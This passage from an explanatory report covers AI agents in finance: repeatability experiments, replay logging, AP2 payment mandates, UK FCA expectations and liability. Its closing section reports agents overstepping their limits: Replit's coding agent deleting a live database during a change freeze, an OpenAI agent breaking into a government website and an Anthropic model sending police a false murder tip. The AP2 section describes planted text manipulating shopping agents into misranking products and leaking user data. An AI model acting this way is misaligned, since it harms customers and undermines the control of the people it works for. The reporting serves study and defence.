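The more serious objection is that the Act is vague, so a firm can spend the money and still not know whether it complies. Even the Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk arrived late, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* notes. Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that it also covers exam marking and border control, so it could not sensibly set one accuracy figure or one list of log entries for every use.

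For credit, a financial supervisor could still specify which details a log must contain, for how long a lender must be able to replay a decision, and what gap in approval rates should trigger a search for a better model. Without standards like these, two competent providers could test the same model and disagree about whether it complies.

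## Experiments on whether language-model agents give repeatable results

Even if a lender keeps complete records of a refused loan, its agent may approve the same application when the lender runs it again. Most agents now use a language model, a type of AI that produces text, to choose each step, and language models don't always give the same answer to the same request. This makes it harder to explain a disputed decision or prove that a fault has been fixed. Several research teams have measured how often results change, some of them on financial tasks.

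### Why answers vary

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, the agent approves 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.2. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token.

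Answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them repeatable. Providers group requests from many customers and process each group together on shared hardware. The size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

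*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The company wrote code that does the arithmetic the same way however many requests are processed together, which made the answers exactly reproducible. Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation, but a lender that rents its model depends on the provider to do it.

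Providers also update the models they host. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, that a firm may therefore be running a different version from the one it validated. An agent's tools can also return different data from one run to the next. If a customer's balance falls between two runs, the agent may correctly reach a different decision, so a fair replay has to use the balance from the first run.

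### The same words, the same decision or the correct decision

A test of repeatability can require three different things. Suppose the hypothetical lender's agent handles one application eight times, and the correct decision is to approve it:

| Result of the eight runs | Same words? | Same decision? | Correct every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight approvals, worded differently | No | Yes | Yes |
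| Eight identical refusals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seven approvals and one refusal | No | No | No |

Identical wording matters for a legal disclaimer, but the applicant cares about the decision. A standard that required identical wording would reject the agent in the first row, the only good one, and accept the agent in the second.

The usual measure of being correct every time is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

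pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 95% success rate has a pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, of 0.95^8, or about 66%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works. With a success rate of 50%, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. A lender needs pass^k because it can't send eight payments and keep only the best one.

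The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose two agents each average a 95% success rate across 100 tasks. One has a 95% chance of success on each task, so its pass^8 is 66%. The other always succeeds on 95 tasks and always fails on five, so its pass^8 is 95%. A tester can tell them apart only by running each task several times. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* that, on programming tasks, the average success rate overstated by up to 17.8 percentage points how much a model could solve without retries. The gap was largest for models of middling ability.

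Small samples can also lead to overestimates of pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight of eight runs. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, eight of those runs chosen at random would all be successes 20% of the time. This is a better estimate of pass^8 than the 43% given by 0.9^8, because raising an uncertain success rate to the eighth power gives a result that is too high on average.

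### τ-bench and its successors

In 2024, Yao and colleagues published τ-bench (tau-bench), which tests customer-service agents and scores them with pass^k. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and takes actions such as issuing refunds or changing bookings. A grader then checks the outcome.

Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing eight times out of eight scores zero on it. A regulator would need someone independent to check the answers before it adopted a test like this.

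The successors are harder to summarise because few comparable results exist. In June 2026, the best τ³-bench score listed by LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, was 72.9%, by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The site listed only four models, all with scores reported by their developers. If 72.9% is an average success rate, pass^8 could be anywhere from 8%, if the failures are spread evenly across the tasks, to 72.9%, if the same tasks always fail.

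Another successor, τ-Knowledge, contains 97 banking tasks and almost 700 documents of bank policy. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran 90 of the tasks three times each with an agent based on DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. With only basic checks on its actions, the agent succeeded in 121 (47%) of the 260 runs that had a usable result.

### Repeated answers in financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, tested whether five models would produce exactly the same text in three financial jobs. The models answered questions about annual reports from Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, turned plain-English questions into database queries, and wrote short client messages in a fixed format. The pair ran each combination of model, job and temperature 16 times. At temperature zero, the shares of identical outputs were:

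| Model (billions of parameters, where published) | Annual reports | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 (8) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count roughly measures its size. Raising the temperature to 0.2 cut Qwen's score on annual reports to 56% but left its other two scores at 100%. Structured output gives a model fewer ways to vary its answers.

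The evidence is too thin to support the two researchers' conclusion that banks should use small models for regulated work and that the largest are unsuitable however a bank configures them. They tested only one model with more than 70 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab got exact repeatability without shrinking the model, by changing the code that runs it. Sixteen identical outputs out of 16 are also compatible with a true rate of identical outputs as low as 81%. Most importantly, two differently worded database queries can return the same figures, so many of the differences may not have mattered.

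*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined agents' decisions rather than their text. Its agents used simulated tools to handle 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions. They could check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score before deciding whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate each alert.

| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision in every run | Same tools in the same order | Correct decisions |
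|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 69% |

Qwen was perfectly consistent largely because it chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, whatever they contained. The correct decision was "dismiss" for 25 of the 50 alerts, so a program that dismissed every alert would be perfectly consistent and 50% accurate. That is more accurate than four of the six models, but the program would miss every sanctioned customer.

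The comparison between models is rough. The Claude models ran at their default temperature because the test software left out the setting, although its logs recorded a temperature of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on only 44 alerts, and no outside expert checked the answer key. Khatchadourian has since removed one of the three original task sets because its totals and labels were inconsistent, and has also removed a claim that consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated. The table still shows that a model can have one without the other.

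### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

The broadest study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026), tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants involving web browsing and handling files. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Many reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature.

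For a task on which an agent succeeds a share p of the time, the team calculates:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three. The formula separates consistency from accuracy, so a high score does not mean that the agent works.

The team also measured whether agents took similar steps and used similar amounts of computing from run to run, whether they coped with faulty tools and reworded instructions, and whether they could predict when they were likely to fail. Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, much less than accuracy. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Many did noticeably worse when the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, although most coped well with tool failures.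 Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because more capable models have more ways to do a task.

On τ-bench, the most common rule breach was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules less often, and serious breaches were rare. An AI model judged the breaches, so these results depend on that model's reliability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

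Readers found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated consistency, and the team corrected it. A regulator that relies on a consistency score should therefore insist on seeing the formula and the individual results.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

Princeton scored GPT-5.5's combined consistency in results, steps and resources at 0.61 on one of the two tests and 0.84 on the other, so even a strong 2026 model varied considerably.

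In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on the 50 transaction alerts and 50 data errors. After excluding cases with invalid records, the *DFAH-Bench* study reports how many runs matched the most common result for their case:

| Share of runs that matched on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 95% | 94% |
| The tools, in order | 69% | 67% |
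| The tools, what the agent asked them and what they returned | 52% | 45% |

The 94% and 95% come from a more lenient measure than the older models' results. The earlier table counts only cases where every run agreed, while the newer measure still gives a case 67% when one run of three disagrees. On the stricter measure, GPT-5.6 Terra was unanimous in at least 85% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in at least 83%, compared with an average of 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 across the same two kinds of task. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows little sign of a large improvement.

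Differences between runs can matter even when the decision is the same, because the agent may have less evidence in one run than in another. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. Its search found a record of 50 similar cases in two of the runs, but in the other it worded the search differently and found no history.

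A newer model can also do worse than an older one. Toloka, an AI data and testing company, ran its own test on both models and found that GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5, including on repeated runs. Toloka could not rule out hidden changes by the provider between the two rounds of testing. None of these studies covers the strongest models released in autumn 2026, which may be more consistent.

A lender can also make an agent more repeatable by giving it less freedom. Khatchadourian gave two small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, a job that always required the same four lookups. In all 99 cases with complete records, each model produced exactly the same decision, steps and final text in all eight runs. This worked because the job was narrow. It would be hard to set the steps in advance for a fraud investigation that depends on what the agent finds.

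### Is consistency worth demanding?

Consistency matters because two applicants with identical files should get the same answer, and because testers can more easily find the cause of an error that recurs every time. A tester can still measure a variable agent's average accuracy by running it more times, so an early version of *Replayable Financial Agents* goes too far in arguing that nobody can trust an accuracy figure until the agent is highly consistent.

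Consistency can also make an agent's errors more harmful. Suppose a lender's agent wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 good applicants. If the errors are random, an applicant who tries again has a 95% chance of approval. If the agent makes these errors because it always refuses people with short credit histories, it will refuse the same 500 applicants every time they apply.

*DFAH-Bench* includes a clear example of consistent error. Khatchadourian tested two AI "gates". When a banking agent proposes an action, such as changing an email address, a gate decides whether to allow it, block it or send it for review. Such a gate is one way to check an agent's authority before a payment. The test used 108 invented situations with explicit rules, and each gate judged every situation three times.

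| | Gate that writes out a decision | Gate that only picks a category |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated decisions | 93% | 99% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 83% | 55% |
| Situations it got wrong all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Actions allowed with required evidence missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

The more consistent gate was much less accurate. Some of the mismatches were harmless, since blocking an action and sending it for review both stop it. But the gate blocked 40 of 107 permitted actions and allowed a third of the actions that lacked required evidence.

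These results also show the limits of a popular safeguard. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running a model several times on important decisions and proceeding only if the answers agree. If each run has an independent 5% chance of error on a yes-or-no decision, three runs will all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases, and a person would have to review the 14% where they disagree. But if the errors repeat, as they did in 46 of the second gate's 108 situations, all three runs give the same wrong answer and nobody reviews it.

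A standard should therefore test whether an agent makes correct decisions in repeated runs, using cases with independently checked answers. Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum scores that an agent must reach before it goes live, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. Requiring identical wording or the same sequence of steps makes little sense. A lender's agent should check the sanctions list every time, but it doesn't matter whether it looks up the customer first.

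### What to store for replay

Replaying an agent's decisions is useful even if the agent isn't perfectly repeatable. If an agent refused an applicant but approves the same application in 14 of 20 replays, the refusal was close to a matter of chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

Replay can also test a repair, but only with enough runs. If an agent makes a mistake in 15% of replays, it has a 44% chance of getting through five replays without one, even if the repair did nothing. The chance of 20 clean replays is only 4%. (Rare failures need far more tests.)

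A record of the application, the model version and the tool calls is not enough to rerun a case faithfully. The lender also needs to keep:

- the temperature and other settings that the software actually sent to the model
- the version of each tool
- the documents and data as they stood at the time, in the order the agent received them
- every failed or unreadable answer, marked as a failure

The mislabelled Claude runs show why the first item matters. The last item matters because older test software in Khatchadourian's experiments could replace an unreadable answer with a default decision without recording the substitution. An agent that often failed to give a readable answer could then look very consistent.

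Even with all this, a lender that rents a model may not be able to confirm that a replay uses the same model. In the July tests, the providers' responses included the model names Khatchadourian had requested, but did not include anything that would verify that the models themselves were unchanged.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In another experiment, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records still matched exactly because the same calls were missing from each. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 runs, because the deleted calls were to optional tools in the rest. Comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, caught the deletions in all 48. Both logs came from the same program, so this comparison would miss a fault that affected both. For payments, the lender could compare its log with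 its bank's records.

### One case number for every step

Complete logs are of little use if nobody can tell which entries belong to the same decision. Suppose the lender's agent makes 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day and spends a minute on each. About ten applications are in progress at any moment, so the time of a tool call doesn't show which applicant it concerned.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checks the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. One agent fetches documents, another reasons about them and a third combines the results. With the system, about four in five cases were finished the same day instead of taking several days. But an internal audit found that the logs of tool calls could not be matched to individual decisions.

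The proposed solution is to attach one case number to every event in an application, including each tool call and each message between agents. A reviewer should be able to use that number to find which facts led to the outcome and whether the agent applied the current, approved policy. Confirming the policy matters because the system had kept an outdated one in its document store and was asking customers for checks they no longer needed. Testing against attackers would probably have missed this error because no attack caused it.

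The messages between agents show how one agent's finding became another's reason. Without them, a lender might know that the system refused an applicant but be unable to give the specific reasons that US law requires. Guda and colleagues also prove, within a formal model, that a reviewer can decide from the case number alone whether the system followed their rules. The proof covers only the chain of recorded events, so it offers little protection if a tool call is never recorded. The evidence that the method works in practice comes from their own deployment.

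A case number takes little work to add compared with most controls, and an examiner can test it by picking ten refused applications and asking for everything recorded under each number. Adding it later is much harder because old log entries will not have it.

### Which evidence to trust

An agent can usually explain its decision in fluent English, and a busy reviewer may be tempted to stop there. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents much as an auditor would, with the agent's own account at the bottom. Applied to the lender, with the main weakness of each kind of evidence added, the ranking looks like this:

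| Evidence, from least to most trusted | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Its stated reason for freezing an account | May not be the real reason |
| Internal records | Logs of tool calls and payments | Staff may be able to edit them |
| Reruns and stress tests | The same case with and without the fraud alert | Results can vary between runs |
| Inspection of the model | Measurements of its internal workings | A supplier may not allow it |
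| External confirmation | The receiving bank's record of a payment | Doesn't show why the agent paid |

The ranking is sensible, but the most trusted evidence doesn't answer every question. A bank statement proves that $3,000 left the account, but the lender needs its own records and a rerun to establish whether the applicant qualified.

The agent's account comes last because its stated reasons can differ from what drove the decision, and its stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. Its account can also sway a checker. In one *DFAH-Bench* test, a banking agent proposed an action based on an expired referral offer. The gate that only picks a category allowed the action in 18 of 20 attempts when it could read the agent's reasoning, but in only 1 of 20 when Khatchadourian removed it. The test covered a single task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, and removing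 the reasoning also shortened the input, which may have affected the result.

Of ten kinds of information a reviewer might need, the studies covered by Ren and colleagues most often recorded the agent's reasoning and stated confidence, which deserve the least trust. They least often recorded reruns on identical inputs, followed by external records. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

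Finding the cause of a failure is harder still when several agents work together. In one test that the survey cites, the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Even with good logs, a lender that uses several agents may therefore have to find the fault by rerunning the case and changing one step at a time until the result changes.

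## AI agents that pay for customers, and the UK regulator's expectations

A lender can decide what its own agent records, but when a customer's AI agent pays for something, the merchant and the bank usually can't see its logs and have to rely on the evidence sent with the payment. They need to know whether they are dealing with an agent, whether the customer consented, and whether the agent stayed within the customer's limits. Signed records called mandates can provide much of this evidence, but they can't show that the agent understood the customer.

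### One purchase from instruction to settlement

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of rules for purchases by AI agents, in 2025. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, released in April 2026, which added support for purchases made while the customer is away.

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate, both digitally signed so that any later change is detectable. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the customer authorised the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits before a basket exists, and a closed form, which covers one exact basket and amount.

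Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy waterproof hiking boots for at most £150 while the customer is at work:

| Step | What happens | Who must be able to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent drafts open mandates with the £150 limit, and the customer approves them on a consent screen | The agent's provider: that the customer agreed to these limits |
| Shopping | The agent finds boots for £140, and the merchant signs the basket | The merchant: what it offered and at what price |
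| Decision | The agent writes closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key | The agent's provider: that this agent acted, and under which permission |
| Checking | The company holding the customer's card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase only; the merchant checks the checkout mandates | Both companies: that £140 is within the limit and that the customer authorised this agent |
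| Settlement | The merchant's payment processor checks the token against the basket and takes the payment | The processor: that the token was meant for this purchase |
| Afterwards | The merchant and the processor issue receipts tied to the closed mandates | Whoever is in a dispute: what the customer allowed and what happened |

The agent creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The customer's open mandates include the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them. Both closed mandates contain the same digest, a short code calculated from the basket that the merchant signed. If the merchant raises the price to £145 after the agent has signed, the digest no longer matches and the checks fail.

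When the customer is present, the process is simpler. The consent screen shows the exact basket, and the customer approves the closed mandates directly.

The limit also has to cover repeat purchases, or the agent could buy £140 boots from each of five merchants. Under AP2, an open mandate can support several purchases only if the customer's limits allow it and the running total stays within them. Each merchant sees only its own sale, so the company holding the card details can better check the total.

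Merchants can recognise an agent by its mandates. UCP (2026), a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. If both sides have agreed to use AP2, UCP requires the business to refuse any purchase without a checkout mandate. The shopping platform must also check the business's signature before showing the customer the basket.

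AP2 does not change how the bank that issued the customer's card processes a payment, so an agent's purchase could look like any other to the bank. The card networks have their own schemes for identifying agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its requests to a merchant's website. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token registered to a particular agent.

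For now, AP2 mainly covers cards and similar methods, where the merchant collects the money. Its developers plan to add instant bank transfers, which are usually harder for customers to reverse.

### What a mandate cannot prove

The boots might turn out not to be waterproof. If the agent misread the description, or a dishonest seller planted text to mislead it, every signature would still be valid:

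| Claim | Does a valid mandate prove it? |
|---|---|
| The customer approved these limits | Yes, if the consent screen showed them accurately and the keys were secure |
| The agent paid for the basket that the merchant offered | Yes |
| The purchase was within the customer's limits | Only for limits written into the mandate |
| The limits captured what the customer wanted | No |
| Nobody misled the agent | No |

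*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a test of a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2. The researchers put misleading text where the agent would read it while shopping. The text could change how the agent ranked products and make it reveal the user's data, even though the signed mandates worked as designed. Valid signatures therefore don't prevent this kind of manipulation, but the test didn't measure how often it happens in real shops.

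Aviv and colleagues studied the newer version, catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight, along with countermeasures. They built their own deployment because no complete public one was available to examine, so real systems may have defences that theirs lacked.

AP2's designers accept that attackers can mislead agents. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) quotes their security document, in which they call preventing such attacks "infeasible" and tell developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 instead relies on the limits in the mandate to cap the damage, so a misled agent with a £150 budget can waste no more than £150. These limits work like hard limits on a trading system, except that the customer chooses the figure.

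The cap works only if someone sets it. According to the same paper, AP2's sample agent for purchases with the customer present creates both mandates without limits. The customer still sees the price before approving the purchase, which reduces the risk. But Citigroup's trader also saw the true value of the basket and clicked "OK", so a limit would be a useful second check. Developers often copy sample code, and one who reused this agent for unattended purchases would have to remember to add limits.

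A budget also can't stop an agent from revealing private information while it shops. That can happen before there is a mandate to check.

### Separating information from authority

An agent can have accurate information and still lack permission to act on it. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, SAGE-Fin, that separates an agent's context from its authority. Context is everything the agent has read or worked out, including documents, prices and earlier conversation. Authority is permission to take one particular action now.

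Suppose the lender's agent has confirmed an applicant's income and set aside $3,000 for the loan. These steps support making the payment but do not authorise it. An agent that treats setting the money aside as permission to pay could skip the final fraud check.

In SAGE-Fin, the agent can only propose the payment. Separate software turns the proposal into a structured request with a recipient, an amount and a purpose, then looks up the evidence that such a payment requires. If the fraud check is missing or out of date, the software records it as an outstanding obligation, which nothing the agent writes can remove. If the required evidence is complete and current, the software issues an authorisation for that exact payment. The payment system accepts only this kind of authorisation, and checks again that nothing relevant has changed before it sends the money.

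If the applicant's bank details change between approval and payment, the old slip no longer works. A slip for reserving money can't be used to send it. Tang and colleagues call these slips "receipts", but the slips come before the action, whereas AP2's receipts record the outcome. A lender needs both kinds so it can later show what it authorised and what happened.

The design would make misleading text less dangerous, because the text could influence an agent's proposals but not authorise them. The design would not help the customer with the leaky boots, since a bad purchase can pass every listed check. The protection also works only if the agent has no other route to the payment system.

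The evidence that SAGE-Fin works is limited. It gave the expected result in all 616 test cases, but the researchers wrote the cases themselves and say the results show only that the software follows its specification. A digital-asset platform has used the part that checks replies to customers. An internal team separate from the developers reviewed that part favourably, but the platform has not released figures. Several of the researchers work in the industry, including one at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

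### What the FCA expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. Existing duties apply in full to firms that use agents. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm builds or buys it, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

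The UK already holds named senior managers accountable for particular parts of a firm, including the AI models in their area. US critics had similarly challenged banks to name a person accountable for each agent. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, give them the information they need and support their financial goals.

The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls they need both in real time and under stress. Controls under stress matter because many customers may use the same agent. If 200,000 of a bank's customers had an agent that moved savings to the best interest rate, and each had £5,000, one rival's offer could draw out £1 billion in an afternoon. Each transfer would be authorised and well within the customer's limit. The bank would need to know beforehand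 whether it could slow the transfers, and on what legal basis.

Banks should also prepare for customers' agents to contact them. They need to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. AP2's mandates could help with the first three, but customers will still need a person they can contact about problems.

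According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. These two options are also AP2's two modes.

Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents provide payment services, arrange credit or give financial advice. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. An app that compares loans might fall outside the rules until an update lets it apply for loans. The FCA says it will intervene if companies offer regulated services without permission.

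These expectations followed the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice published on 19 October. The FCA drew the examples from its supervision, contact with the industry and testing programmes. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The firm advises companies to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

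The FCA warns against relying too heavily on AI providers, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. A bank that is responsible for a model it rents needs to be able to keep serving customers when the provider changes or withdraws it. By the end of November, the FCA was also calling for clear limits on agents to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's (2026) *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

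The examples may have practical consequences even though they are not new rules. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms.

### Why banks restrict outside agents

The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Banks have good reasons to be cautious. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

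Many fraud checks look for signs that someone other than the customer is in control, such as an unfamiliar device or unusually fast typing. A legitimate agent can trigger all of these checks. Suppose software logs in to 10,000 of a bank's accounts in a day, and thieves control 100 of those logins. Blocking all of them would turn away 9,900 genuine customers, while relaxing the checks would let the thieves into 100 accounts. Signed proof of an agent's identity and authority would help the bank tell genuine logins from fraudulent ones, so restrictions make more sense now than they will once such proof is common.

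Sharing passwords makes the problem worse. A customer who gives an agent their banking password lets it do everything they can do, including adding new payees. The bank can't see that the customer meant only to let the agent pay the gas bill.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, UK bank customers can use authorised companies to start payments from their accounts, and a bank can block one of these companies only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. An AI agent run by an authorised company therefore has a stronger claim to access than one that logs in with the customer's password.

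### Who bears the loss

The FCA also told firms to weigh the liabilities that they could take on by accepting agents' instructions. It did not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. UK and US payment laws predate these agents, and under both the main question is whether the customer authorised the payment. The likely results are:

| What goes wrong | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| A thief pays with stolen card details | The bank, although the customer may have to bear up to £35 | Mostly the bank; the customer's share is usually capped at $50 if they report a lost or stolen card promptly |
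| The agent pays more than the customer allowed | Probably the bank, but it may dispute this if the customer shared a password | Often the customer, if they gave the agent access to their bank account |
| The agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong thing | The customer, unless the merchant or the agent's provider is at fault | The same |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into making a bank transfer within its limit | Unclear | Usually the customer |

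The second row shows the largest difference. In the UK, a bank that refuses a refund has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. In the US, the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, makes a customer who gives someone access fully liable if that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary gives relatives and colleagues as examples, and courts would have to decide whether it extends to an AI agent or the company running it.

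The last row is unclear in the UK. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster deceives the consumer into making a bank transfer. If the fraudster deceived only the agent, a bank could argue that the rule does not cover the loss because nobody deceived the consumer. That would be odd, since the consumer was no more careless than the people the rule protects.

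If an agent buys boots that the seller described as waterproof and they leak, the customer can claim against the seller, and a UK credit card company is often jointly liable for purchases over £100. If the description was accurate and the agent misread it, the customer's only claim may be against the agent's provider, whose terms may exclude such claims.

Mandates would make some of these disputes easier to resolve, though not always in the customer's favour. If an agent paid £900 on a £150 mandate, the customer could prove that the agent exceeded its authority. If a seller misled the agent into spending £149, the same mandate would help the bank prove that the customer authorised the payment. Better evidence of consent therefore shifts some losses to customers unless the law also deals with misled agents.

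### Existing rules or specific ones

The FCA states on its website: "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, largely supported this position. It did not recommend AI-specific regulation or wholesale reform, according to Freshfields (2026).

The approach has advantages. The FCA's duties already apply to agents, so firms can't claim to be waiting for rules, and those duties are binding, unlike the OCC's examiner framework. AP2 began supporting unattended purchases within about a year of its launch, so a detailed rule based on the first version would have missed this harder case. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks, had argued against introducing extra regulation or guidance prematurely.

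But firms have found it hard to work out what the existing rules require of AI in new situations, according to Latham & Watkins. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. TheCityUK, which represents the wider financial industry, also reported that its members wanted specific points in the existing rules clarified.

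The committee asked for guidance on applying rules, which the FCA can give while still refusing to write an AI rulebook, so the two disagree less than it first appears. The October examples and November statement partly meet the request, but firms must still decide how quickly they need to be able to stop an agent and how long they need to keep a mandate.

The FCA is also moving towards more specific expectations. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that it plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, and a "policy sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to review within three to six months which activities need authorisation. The FCA can't add to those activities alone, because Parliament decides which ones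 need authorisation.

According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review found that shared dependence on the same AI systems creates risks outside the supervision of individual firms. In the savings example, every bank could have good controls and still lose deposits at the same time if one popular agent gave all its users the same advice.

Liability most clearly needs a specific rule. Examples of good practice can help a bank improve its controls, but they don't determine whether the bank, the seller, the agent's provider or the customer bears the loss when the seller misleads an agent. Until the law settles this, each company has an incentive to exclude its liability in its terms, which customers are least able to do. The rule need not mention a particular technology and could, for instance, treat deceiving a customer's agent as deceiving the customer.

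## Agents that acted outside their instructions, and how the incidents were handled

An AI agent can do damage without spending money or being deceived. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to stop making changes. In mid-2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. None of the three incidents is known to have caused lasting harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic took almost three months to notice and report theirs.

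### Replit's coding agent

Replit's AI agent builds software from customers' descriptions of what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days using the agent to build an app for a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

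The freeze was evidently just an instruction that the agent had to choose to follow, since no software blocked the deletion. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that both the app and the database were on Replit, and the agent had enough access to delete live data.

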